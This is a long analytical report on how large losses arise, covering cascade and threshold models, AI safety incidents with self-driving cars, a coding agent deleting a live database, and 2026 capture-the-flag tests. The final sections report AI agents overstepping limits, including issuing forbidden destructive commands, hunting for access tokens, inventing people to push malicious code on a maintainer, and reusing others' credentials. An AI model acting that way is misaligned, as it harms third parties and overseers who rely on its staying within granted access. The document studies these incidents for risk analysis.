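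An assessor who knows every condition may still not know which combinations are dangerous. Fifty conditions make 2,118,760 different sets of five. Checking them all at one minute each, day and night, would take four years, and a fifty-first condition would add another 230,300 sets. Most of the sets must be harmless. If each condition is independently present in 1 use out of 20, about one use in ten has at least five at once, and a product that failed that often would not stay on the market. The assessor is therefore looking for a few dangerous sets among two million. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010), a study of power grids, concludes that methods which rely on listing every possibility in detail "must fail".

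This supports only a narrow version of the foresight claim, because people can prevent the dangerous set without identifying it. Eliminating any one of the fifty conditions rules out the 211,876 sets that contain it, a tenth of the total.

### Faults that cause more faults

In a cascade, one fault causes others, which cause others in turn. Mathematicians model this as a *branching process*. If each fault causes m further faults on average, and m is less than 1, a single initial fault leads to an expected total of

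1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

The average cascade contains 2 faults when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9, and 100 when m is 0.99. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 adds one fault for every eleven, which an engineer watching individual faults could easily miss, but it makes the average cascade ten times as large. A marginal condition that raises m slightly, such as a somewhat heavier load, can therefore matter a great deal in a system where m is already close to 1, but would hardly matter where m is 0.2.

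When each fault causes one more on average (m = 1), the expected total number of faults is infinite in a system of unlimited size. The probability of a cascade of exactly s faults is then roughly proportional to s^(−3/2), so the chance of one larger than s falls as s^(−1/2), a tail exponent of 0.5. Cascades larger than 100s are therefore only ten times rarer than those larger than s. When m is above 1, some cascades die out early by luck and the rest grow until little is left to fail. For a system of 1,000 components that starts with one failure on average, *Testing branching process estimators of cascading failure with data from a simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) puts the chance that all 1,000 fail at 2.5% when m is 1 and 79.7% when m is 2.

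The model can be tested on data from real power grids. Dobson and Carreras used ten years of records from a North American utility, covering 8,864 transmission line outages. They treated outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, which gave 5,227 cascades. Within a cascade, they treated outages more than a minute apart as successive stages. The first stages contained 6,254 outages and the second stages 1,143, so m began at 1,143/6,254, or 0.18. It then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in later stages, and levelled off at around 0.75.

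The overall average of m was 0.29. At that value, each initial outage leads to a total of about 1.4 outages, counting itself, which is right for the typical event. But once a cascade is well under way and m has reached 0.75, each outage leads to a total of four. An assessor who used the average would badly underestimate the long cascades, which are the ones that can cause blackouts. When Dobson and Carreras let m rise from stage to stage, the model closely matched the recorded cascade sizes. Because they had estimated m from the same records, the match shows that the model fits those records, and predicting new data would be a harder test. Even if the model fit perfectly, a utility could use it to estimate how many lines it would lose, but not which ones.

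Protection against single faults may make cascades rarer without making the worst ones small. Grid operators commonly follow the "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to keep running after losing any one line. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, simulated grids that met this rule and then removed two lines at random. In about 97% of runs, no other line became overloaded. But in their model of the western US grid, a cascade that did start was quite likely to become large. The size of the largest blackouts depended on the order in which lines tripped. These blackouts typically took out about 40% of the lines if all the overloaded lines failed at once, but about 6% if only the most overloaded line failed at each step.

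For AI agents, m might be the number of other agents that act on one agent's mistake or copy its behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how this could happen in a power grid run by AI, where trading agents might all follow one another. The study is based on scenarios and earlier literature, so it gives no value for m. Without one, the formula shows only that a group of agents would be dangerous if m were close to 1, not that m is close to 1.

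### Crossing a threshold

Some systems change little as conditions worsen and then change suddenly. A ball in a shallow dip on a table stays there as the table slowly tilts, until the dip disappears and the ball rolls away. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies the mathematics of such jumps to AI.

The model describes the state of an AI system by a single number, for example how far its behaviour has moved from what its developers intended. A second number, the control parameter c, fluctuates at random. While c is below a threshold, the system stays near a safe state and causes no loss. Above the threshold the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, and the farther it goes, the greater the loss. Perrier concludes that, for a very large loss y,

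P(loss > y) ≈ P(c > threshold).

If this is right, limiting the chance of crossing the threshold also limits the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is 1 and c follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The chance of crossing is then 0.6%. If the mean rises by 5%, to 0.84, the chance becomes 2.3%, almost four times as high. A small rise in one quantity is enough to cause this increase, so no coincidence is necessary.

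However, the derivation is flawed because the theorem uses two assumptions that contradict each other. It requires the system to land extremely far away as soon as it crosses the threshold, but it also assumes, as in Perrier's worked example, that the distance starts from zero and is proportional to the square root of how far c has gone past the threshold. To move ten times as far, the system then needs c to go a hundred times as far past the threshold. A crossing by itself therefore leads to almost no loss, and a heavy tail appears only if c already fluctuates wildly enough to produce one.

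A simpler result still holds if every crossing causes a jump of at least a certain size. The chance of a loss at least that large is then the chance of crossing, which is 0.6% or 2.3% in the example.

Perrier acknowledges a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk" and leaves open what c would be. It could be the computing power used in training, how independently the system acts, or the strength of an attack on it. Until someone identifies and measures c, nobody can tell how close a system is to its threshold, or whether it has one. The paper sets out conditions under which an AI system would fail suddenly but offers no evidence that any real system meets them.

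### Designs tuned to expected trouble

Good engineering can create the conditions for a large loss. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle called their theory of this *highly optimised tolerance*. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A spark lands somewhere on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks are likely and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average.

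Planting at random works only up to a certain density. Above that density, the trees join into one huge cluster, and a single spark can burn most of the forest. A forester can plant far more densely by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks, and over 90% of the grid still holds living trees after an average fire. The best plan puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare, so frequent fires stay small but a spark in a rarely hit area burns a large stand. With this plan, fire sizes follow a power law even when the pattern of sparks has no heavy tail.

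Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, give the general rule. A designer has a fixed amount of protection to divide among kinds of disturbance. In the simplest case, doubling the protection against one kind halves the loss each time it happens. The lowest average loss then comes from

protection ∝ √(probability), and so loss per event ∝ 1/√(probability).

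Suppose one fault occurs 100 times a year and another once a year. A designer has 11 units of protection to divide between them, and each occurrence causes a loss of 100 divided by the units assigned to that fault. Assigning 10 units to the common fault and 1 to the rare one minimizes the total annual loss. Each common fault then causes a loss of 10 and the rare fault a loss of 100, for a total of 1,100 a year, about 40% less than the roughly 1,840 under an equal split. But if the rare fault becomes as frequent as the common one, annual losses under this plan rise to 11,000, about three times the roughly 3,640 under an equal split.

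Tuned systems are also sensitive to small flaws. A stray tree in a firebreak is a marginal condition because it lets the fire through, whereas one more tree in a randomly planted forest makes no difference to the pattern of fires. Carlson and Doyle think it is hard to predict which details matter in a tuned system, which supports the foresight claim. Still, an assessor can use their model to decide where to look, because the largest losses occur where the designers expected the least trouble. An AI developer who builds safeguards mainly against the attacks that testers see most often would make the same trade as the forester.

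In one version of the forest model, the forester can avoid the trade with little loss of yield. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, gave the forester a stronger dislike of large fires than of small ones. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion, and fires no longer destroyed the whole forest. They warned that the loss could be larger in other models. Real systems also seldom have a single designer. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the single engineer with many self-interested players who each make their own decisions, which is closer to the situation of the companies that build and deploy AI.

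### Systems that reach the edge on their own

In 1987, the Danish physicist Per Bak, with Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, proposed a different explanation for heavy tails. They argued that some systems move to a critical point on their own, and that at this point the same small push can cause a disturbance of any size. They called this *self-organised criticality*.

*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) describes the standard illustration in detail, a pile of sand on a grid. Grains fall one at a time on random squares. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple as well. Sand leaves only at the edges. After a while the pile settles into a state in which most grains cause little or no toppling and a few set off avalanches across the whole grid. Because the grains are identical,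 the size of an avalanche depends entirely on the state of the pile where the grain lands.

*25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) quotes a review in which Bak cited the old line about a kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail and called such contingency "the hallmark of the critical state". If he was right, a severe incident would have the same kind of cause as a trivial one, so looking for a special cause would be a mistake. Watkins and colleagues are sympathetic to the theory but consider this its most speculative form. Computer models confirm that systems can tune themselves to a critical point, but Watkins and colleagues find no unambiguous evidence for any of the broader claims.

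Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and others had suggested that power grids organise themselves in this way, which would put m close to 1. Kornbluth and colleagues doubt the proposed mechanism. They cite an earlier simulation in which engineers kept upgrading a grid as demand grew, and the blackout sizes settled into an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail. They think a financial compromise is a more likely explanation. Companies want to avoid the catastrophes that happen when m exceeds 1, but they don't want to pay to keep m much lower than that. This is the cost pressure that Rasmussen described.

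Bak therefore disagrees with Carlson and Doyle about why large losses happen. In the sandpile, chance turns a small event into a large one, whereas the designers of the tuned forest accepted the large loss in exchange for many small savings, even if they did not realise it. When disturbances start to arrive in new places, the tuned forest does much worse, while a random forest at its critical point has the same distribution of fires as before.

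### What each mechanism would leave in the records

If these mechanisms operate in AI systems, a good set of incident records should show different things for each.

| Mechanism | Sizes of losses | Other signs in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | No particular pattern | Incidents increase in step with use, and bunch together in time if there is a common cause |
| Cascade, m below or at 1 | Many small losses and a power law, with a cut-off that moves outwards as m approaches 1 | Faults follow one another in stages |
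| Cascade, m above 1 | Either very small or system-wide | Faults multiply until the system runs out of parts or someone stops them |
| Threshold | Little or no loss, then a large one | One quantity changes gradually before the jump |
| Highly optimised tolerance | Power law | The worst losses come from disturbances that designers thought rare |
| Self-organised criticality | Power law | Large and small losses have the same kinds of trigger |

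Near misses would be especially useful for understanding coincidences. In the example with five independent conditions, exactly four occur together 95 times for every time all five do. Adding the common cause lowers that ratio to about five to one. A company that sees few near misses for each severe incident might therefore conclude that it is catching problems early when its safeguards are failing together.

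The sizes of losses are much less informative, because several mechanisms produce similar tails. Marković and Gros show that over a limited range a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, can look just like a power law. Telling them apart takes large data sets that span several orders of magnitude. They cite Clauset and colleagues, who re-examined data that earlier researchers had fitted with power laws. Some of the data followed exponential or log-normal distributions, and in other cases no alternative was clearly better. With a tail exponent of 1, only about ten incidents in a thousand are more than 100 times the size of the smallest, and identifying the distribution depends mostly on these few.

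Even knowing the exponent exactly might not identify the mechanism. For forest fires, Newman and colleagues derived a tail exponent of 1.5 from highly optimised tolerance, but the measured value is about 0.5. Manning and colleagues obtained 0.5 from a version of the theory in which firebreaks are scarce. That version may be correct for real forests, but a theory that can produce either number gains little support from matching one of them. Carlson and Doyle, who proposed the theory, considered the power law the least important feature of a tuned system. They suggested replacing a carefully designed part with a more random one and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes radically. That test requires an experiment, so it can't be done with a list of past incidents.

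## Investigations of accidents with AI in use

Investigators can often find out why an incident happened, which a list of past incidents seldom shows. They collect logs, question the people involved and simulate what would have happened if something had been different. Three cases involving self-driving cars and one involving a coding agent are known in enough detail to compare. For each, we can ask what triggered it, which standing conditions and amplifiers it needed, what warnings came first, and whether anyone had already described that type of failure.

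### Taking away one condition at a time

An analyst can test the coincidence claim in these cases the same way as for Knight, by considering for each condition in turn whether the harm would still have been severe if that condition had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. A simulation or a track test gives a better answer than imagining the outcome.

Accidents pass this test too easily. A missing safeguard counts as a condition, and after any accident someone can think of a safeguard that would have stopped it. Passing therefore means little until the analyst checks how often each condition was present on ordinary days. If five conditions are each present one day in twenty, it is a real coincidence when all five occur together. But if four are always present and the fifth occurs every few weeks, the system will fail every few weeks, and it would be misleading to call that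 bad luck.

The test can also miss a cause. If two fires reach a house together and either could have destroyed it, removing one would not have saved the house, so neither seems necessary.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

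The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software changed her label several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still.

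The software did not place the woman fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in such cases so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. The pause gave the operator a chance to take over, but the car did not alert the operator. When the pause ended, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

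The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. Her last look down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react.

Several changes would each probably have saved the woman's life, including leaving on the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when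 Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber later resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and leaving Volvo's braking on.

The crash passes the test, but the gap in the software, the disabled braking and the one-second pause were present on every trip. Only two conditions varied. A pedestrian crossed in front of the car away from a crosswalk, which operators told the NTSB they routinely encountered, and the operator was looking away, as she did for a third of the drive. If her glances were unrelated to what was on the road, the chance that she would be looking down when a pedestrian needed her to react was about one in three. The chance of a crash was somewhat lower, because a short glance would have left time to brake. The coincidence was therefore not very improbable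 in that car on that night. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times without killing anyone, presumably because most operators were watching the road when they needed to react. For much of that time, each car had also carried a second person.

Uber removed the second person from its test cars in September and October 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the driver's seat.

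On March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, e-mailed executives and lawyers. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Fortune (2018) quotes him blaming the poor behaviour of either the operator or the technology. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car.

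Miller's figure implies about 14 damaged cars in one month. Uber's records for the NTSB listed only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over a year and a half, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may also have counted scrapes and damage from manual driving, so his e-mail is a poor measure of how dangerous the automated system was. It is better evidence of foresight, because he named a safeguard whose absence mattered five days later.

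Uber and the NTSB had also identified the danger beforehand. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, so the company had foreseen the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it. After a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had recommended that six makers of partly automated cars find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. This evidence contradicts the claim that the danger was hard to foresee. But Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing. Like Knight, it never made an assessment that would show whether careful people would have missed the combination of conditions.

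The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Its own evidence suggests that Uber's failings should rank first. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer. If most people's attention lapses in that job, inattention is a constant risk that Uber created by designing the job that way.

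### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her, according to Fortune (2024), but she survived.

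Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent identified three errors (Carrier Management, 2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car moved on when it should have made an emergency stop.

The trigger was much rarer than in the Uber crash, since one car seldom throws a pedestrian in front of another. The accident would not have happened without the first driver. If the robotaxi had not tried to pull over afterward, it would still have run the woman over but would not have dragged her, so which event counts as the cause depends on which harm the analyst means. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) argued that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having the car wait for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to move,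 or by keeping a safety driver on board. Either measure would have worked without anyone predicting how a person might end up under the car.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the road. Cruise's software also pulled over after a very uncommon kind of crash, and doing so caused much of the harm.

Regulators had mentioned this class of failure only briefly. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, issued guidance that listed an automated car's behaviour after a crash among twelve safety elements. The NTSB noted that the guidance was voluntary and gave developers little detail on how to achieve these aims. The listing is therefore much weaker evidence of foresight than Uber's jaywalking dummies.

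Cruise's conduct after the crash made matters worse for the company. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Cruise submitted a crash report that omitted the dragging. On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company later shut down.

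Much of what the public knows about these events comes from investigators whom Cruise paid. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators, represented both Cruise and its owner, GM. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but wrote nothing about GM's. Cruise stated in a filing that a judge at California's utilities regulator had told it to attach the firm's report to its settlement request, so the company had a stake in what the report said. The findings about the three technical errors are probably reliable, because they count against the client. It is much less clear how far GM's wishes affected the decision to run cars without safety drivers.

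### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, a failure that required hardly any coincidence of conditions. In September 2025 a car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month. By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 similar violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall that month. The Austin count had passed 20 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

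The trigger was a bus making an ordinary stop. This type of failure was foreseeable, since traffic law throughout the United States forbids it. The district reported no injuries, so these events were hazards or near misses. An injury would also have required a child to step into the road at the wrong moment, which Waymo did not control.

Repeated failures can also show that engineers have not fully understood a fault. The violations continued after the November update, which suggests that engineers had not found the whole cause. A low overall crash rate would not have revealed the problem, because robotaxis encounter stopped school buses on only a small part of their mileage.

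### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and customer records. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that those firms relied on. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest accounts come from two interested parties. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, which hosted the database, wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

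The accounts agree on most of the sequence. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation, in nine seconds.

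Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to a workspace or a project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make clear which to choose. Abdelwahab is more specific about which tokens existed, and his concession supports Crane's complaint that nothing warned him. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab described limited where a token worked but not what it could do there, so a token for the database's project might still have deleted the volume.

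The two men also gave different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed both, and that his latest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab said that the command only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway kept separate disaster copies elsewhere. Abdelwahab's account proved correct. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of April 27 in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Crane had written his longer account before that message, when more than 30 hours had passed without Railway telling him whether recovery was possible. Articles based only on that account wrongly describe the loss as permanent.

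The incident still disrupted PocketOS's customers that weekend. People arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment histories and e-mails. PocketOS itself narrowly avoided a ruinous loss.

A delay before deletion would most clearly have helped. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, but its programming interface deleted volumes immediately. Railway added a delay there within days. At least from the customer's side, the backup arrangement was a common cause of failure, because the same command removed both the data and access to its backups.

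Before this accident, Abdelwahab's post *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* had described the same kind of accident, in which people delete their production systems by mistake, and announced that the 48-hour delay now covered storage volumes. The post's sample code deletes a volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay or lacks certain details. The agent may not have reached that exact code, but Railway had evidently built the right safeguard and left a way around it.

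Agents had caused similar damage before. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Crane listed earlier cases in which Cursor's agent had ignored instructions, including a bug that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged in December 2025.

The marginal condition in this incident was the stray token. It had done no harm in its file, and an engineer with a credential problem in a test area would probably have asked a colleague for help. The agent searched instead, which made the token much more likely to be used than if it could only have been found by chance. An assessor who estimated the risk from how often staff misused old tokens would have underestimated it.

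Crane also relied on a written "confession" that the agent produced when he asked why it had deleted the data. According to the confession, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in the action. The project's written rules are more informative, because they forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, and the agent issued one anyway. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

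### The case against chance

In all four cases, people had made the important decisions long before the trigger. *Machine Failing*, a study of military accidents involving software, builds a general theory on similar observations. It attributes such accidents to how armed forces buy software and how contractors develop it.

Three of its four cases are accidents. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down British and American aircraft. In 2017 the destroyer John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and 10 sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.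 In its own review, the Navy admitted that designers tend to add automation without considering how it affects operators trained on older equipment. The fourth case, included for contrast, is software that a military team developed in close contact with its users and that was used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

*Machine Failing* argues that normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both start too late, because they examine what a military organisation does with a system once it is in service. By then, contractors and procurement officials have already settled the design. According to a study of military aviation mishaps cited in *Machine Failing*, 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage.

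Militaries usually develop systems by the "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the software, and testing comes near the end. Operators have little say before then, which can result in a confusing display or control panel. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, recalled testing an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Developers who rarely meet operators also don't learn how people will really use the system, so some weaknesses stay hidden. Testing reveals others, but by then redesign is too expensive. Large contractors have little reason to change a method that wins them contracts, and senior procurement officials built their careers on it.

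In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists had written a correction but did not hurry to install it, because they thought crews were unlikely to leave the computer running long enough for the error to matter. *Machine Failing* concludes that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause and had a remedy.

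That is a strong argument against the claim that nobody can foresee such accidents, but a weaker one against the claim that they need a coincidence. The timing error did little harm until a crew ran the computer for a long time and a missile then arrived, so the long run was a marginal condition, though an easy one to expect in a war. The study goes too far when it adds that a better Army organisation could not have prevented the deaths, because a firm order to restart the computer regularly would have kept the error small. The study also describes a false warning of a Soviet nuclear attack in 1979 as a coincidence that would have been hard to predict. Someone had loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed.

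Three accidents and one success cannot show how much the waterfall method adds to the risk. If most military software is developed with this method, then so is most military software that has never killed anyone. Estimating the added risk would require comparing accident rates for similar systems developed with different methods.

The AI cases fit the broad argument that companies' choices explain the harm better than bad luck does. Uber chose to disable Volvo's braking, Cruise chose a pullover as the response to a side impact, and Railway chose to let its programming interface delete data immediately. But none of these choices came from a slow, sequential process that kept users at a distance, so the cases fit the more specific argument badly. Uber revised its software continually, and its operators sat in the cars every day and flagged odd behaviour on a tablet. It had plenty of feedback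 about jaywalkers and still did not allow for them. Railway could change its interface within days, and did so once a customer's data had been deleted. Faster development gives a company more chances to correct a dangerous choice, but it helps only if someone treats the choice as dangerous.

Investigators can weigh design against chance by checking whether the same weakness causes trouble again under new circumstances. If design matters most, failures should recur until somebody changes the design, as they did with Waymo and the school buses, but an unrepaired system should usually keep working without incident if chance matters most. Companies rarely leave a system unrepaired after a disaster, so the clearest evidence comes from the minor failures before it.

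### The cases side by side

The table includes Dhahran because it is the military case in which the sequence of cause and effect is clearest.

| Case | Trigger | Standing conditions and amplifiers | Earlier warnings | A change that would probably have prevented the worst harm | Had anyone described the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | No allowance for jaywalkers, Volvo braking off, one distracted operator | 18 phone violations and Miller's e-mail | Volvo braking on, or an attentive operator | Yes, in Uber's own training |
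| Cruise, 2023 | Another driver threw a woman in front of the car | Automatic pullover, no safety driver | None established | A remote check before moving | Only as a heading in federal guidance |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | School bus making a normal stop | Software that did not reliably wait | Repeated violations | No severe harm; stopping for the bus would remove the hazard | Yes, in traffic law |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Mismatched credential in a test area | Powerful stored token, instant deletion, linked backups | Replit and earlier Cursor cases | A delay before deletion | Yes, by Railway |
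| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Incoming Scud | Timing error that grew between restarts | Specialists knew of the error | A restart or the available correction | Yes, by the specialists |

The last column can't be used to estimate how often foresight succeeds, because investigated accidents are not a random sample of accidents, let alone of the occasions when the same conditions were present. The NTSB went to Tempe because someone had died. Cruise commissioned its investigations after losing its permits, and the PocketOS case became widely known because an angry founder published a long account. A company that restored its data without publicity would not appear in the table.

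This selection probably exaggerates the number of conditions that accidents need and the number of people who foresaw them. Long investigations find more contributing causes than short ones, and an accident with one obvious cause seldom gets a long investigation. Journalists and lawyers then search the company's e-mails for ignored warnings. Later studies often have the same limits. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, reanalysed the Tempe crash with a version of Reason's model and acknowledged that such work depends mainly on what the official investigators could find. He also warned of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Uber had run its cars with a single operator for about five months before the crash, and few people outside the company would have questioned that decision if the woman had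 crossed half a minute later.

A fair comparison also has to include ordinary days. Uber could have made one, because cameras in its cars filmed the operators. A random sample of those recordings would have shown how often operators looked away on trips when nobody stepped into the road.

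## The agent incidents during security tests in July 2026

In July and August 2026, a British government institute and three AI companies disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations, or tried to, during tests of their hacking skills. These tests copy a training game called capture the flag, in which the player breaks into a simulated network and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The attacks should stay inside the simulation. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking to measure the most a model can do.

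These events are better seen as precursors than as severe incidents, because none caused grave harm. They are unusually informative because the testers also kept logs of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the events can be compared with ordinary runs. Uber never made a similar comparison with ordinary days.

### Ten runs out of 122

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable new models, was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

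In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise, according to the technical report excerpted by Willison (2026). The agent invented people to vouch for the code and pressed a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, which makes the incident a near miss.

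AISI named several contributing factors. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The test was not monitored in real time. OpenAI (2026) explained in an August 4 post that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't tell them how they were allowed to use the internet.

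AISI's own evidence counts against giving much weight to the faulty prompt, even though such a small error in a routine test looks like a marginal condition. In some runs, the agent attacked third parties even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so correcting the prompt would not have prevented all of these actions. Restricting internet access to approved destinations would have stopped most or all of them, whatever the prompt said. AISI reported that all its other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls.

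The ten affected runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reported that in the one affected GPT-5.6 Sol run, the model used a credential that another company's agent had left in public view. If the agent that left the messages had behaved differently, several later runs might have passed without incident.

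If the 43 runs were independent, nine affected runs would put the rate at which Mythos 5 would do the same again between about 11% and 35%, with 95% confidence. Some runs influenced others, so the true uncertainty is wider. For the same reason, comparing runs that had correct prompts with runs that had faulty ones would be unreliable unless the analyst first removed every run in which an agent used something another agent had left behind.

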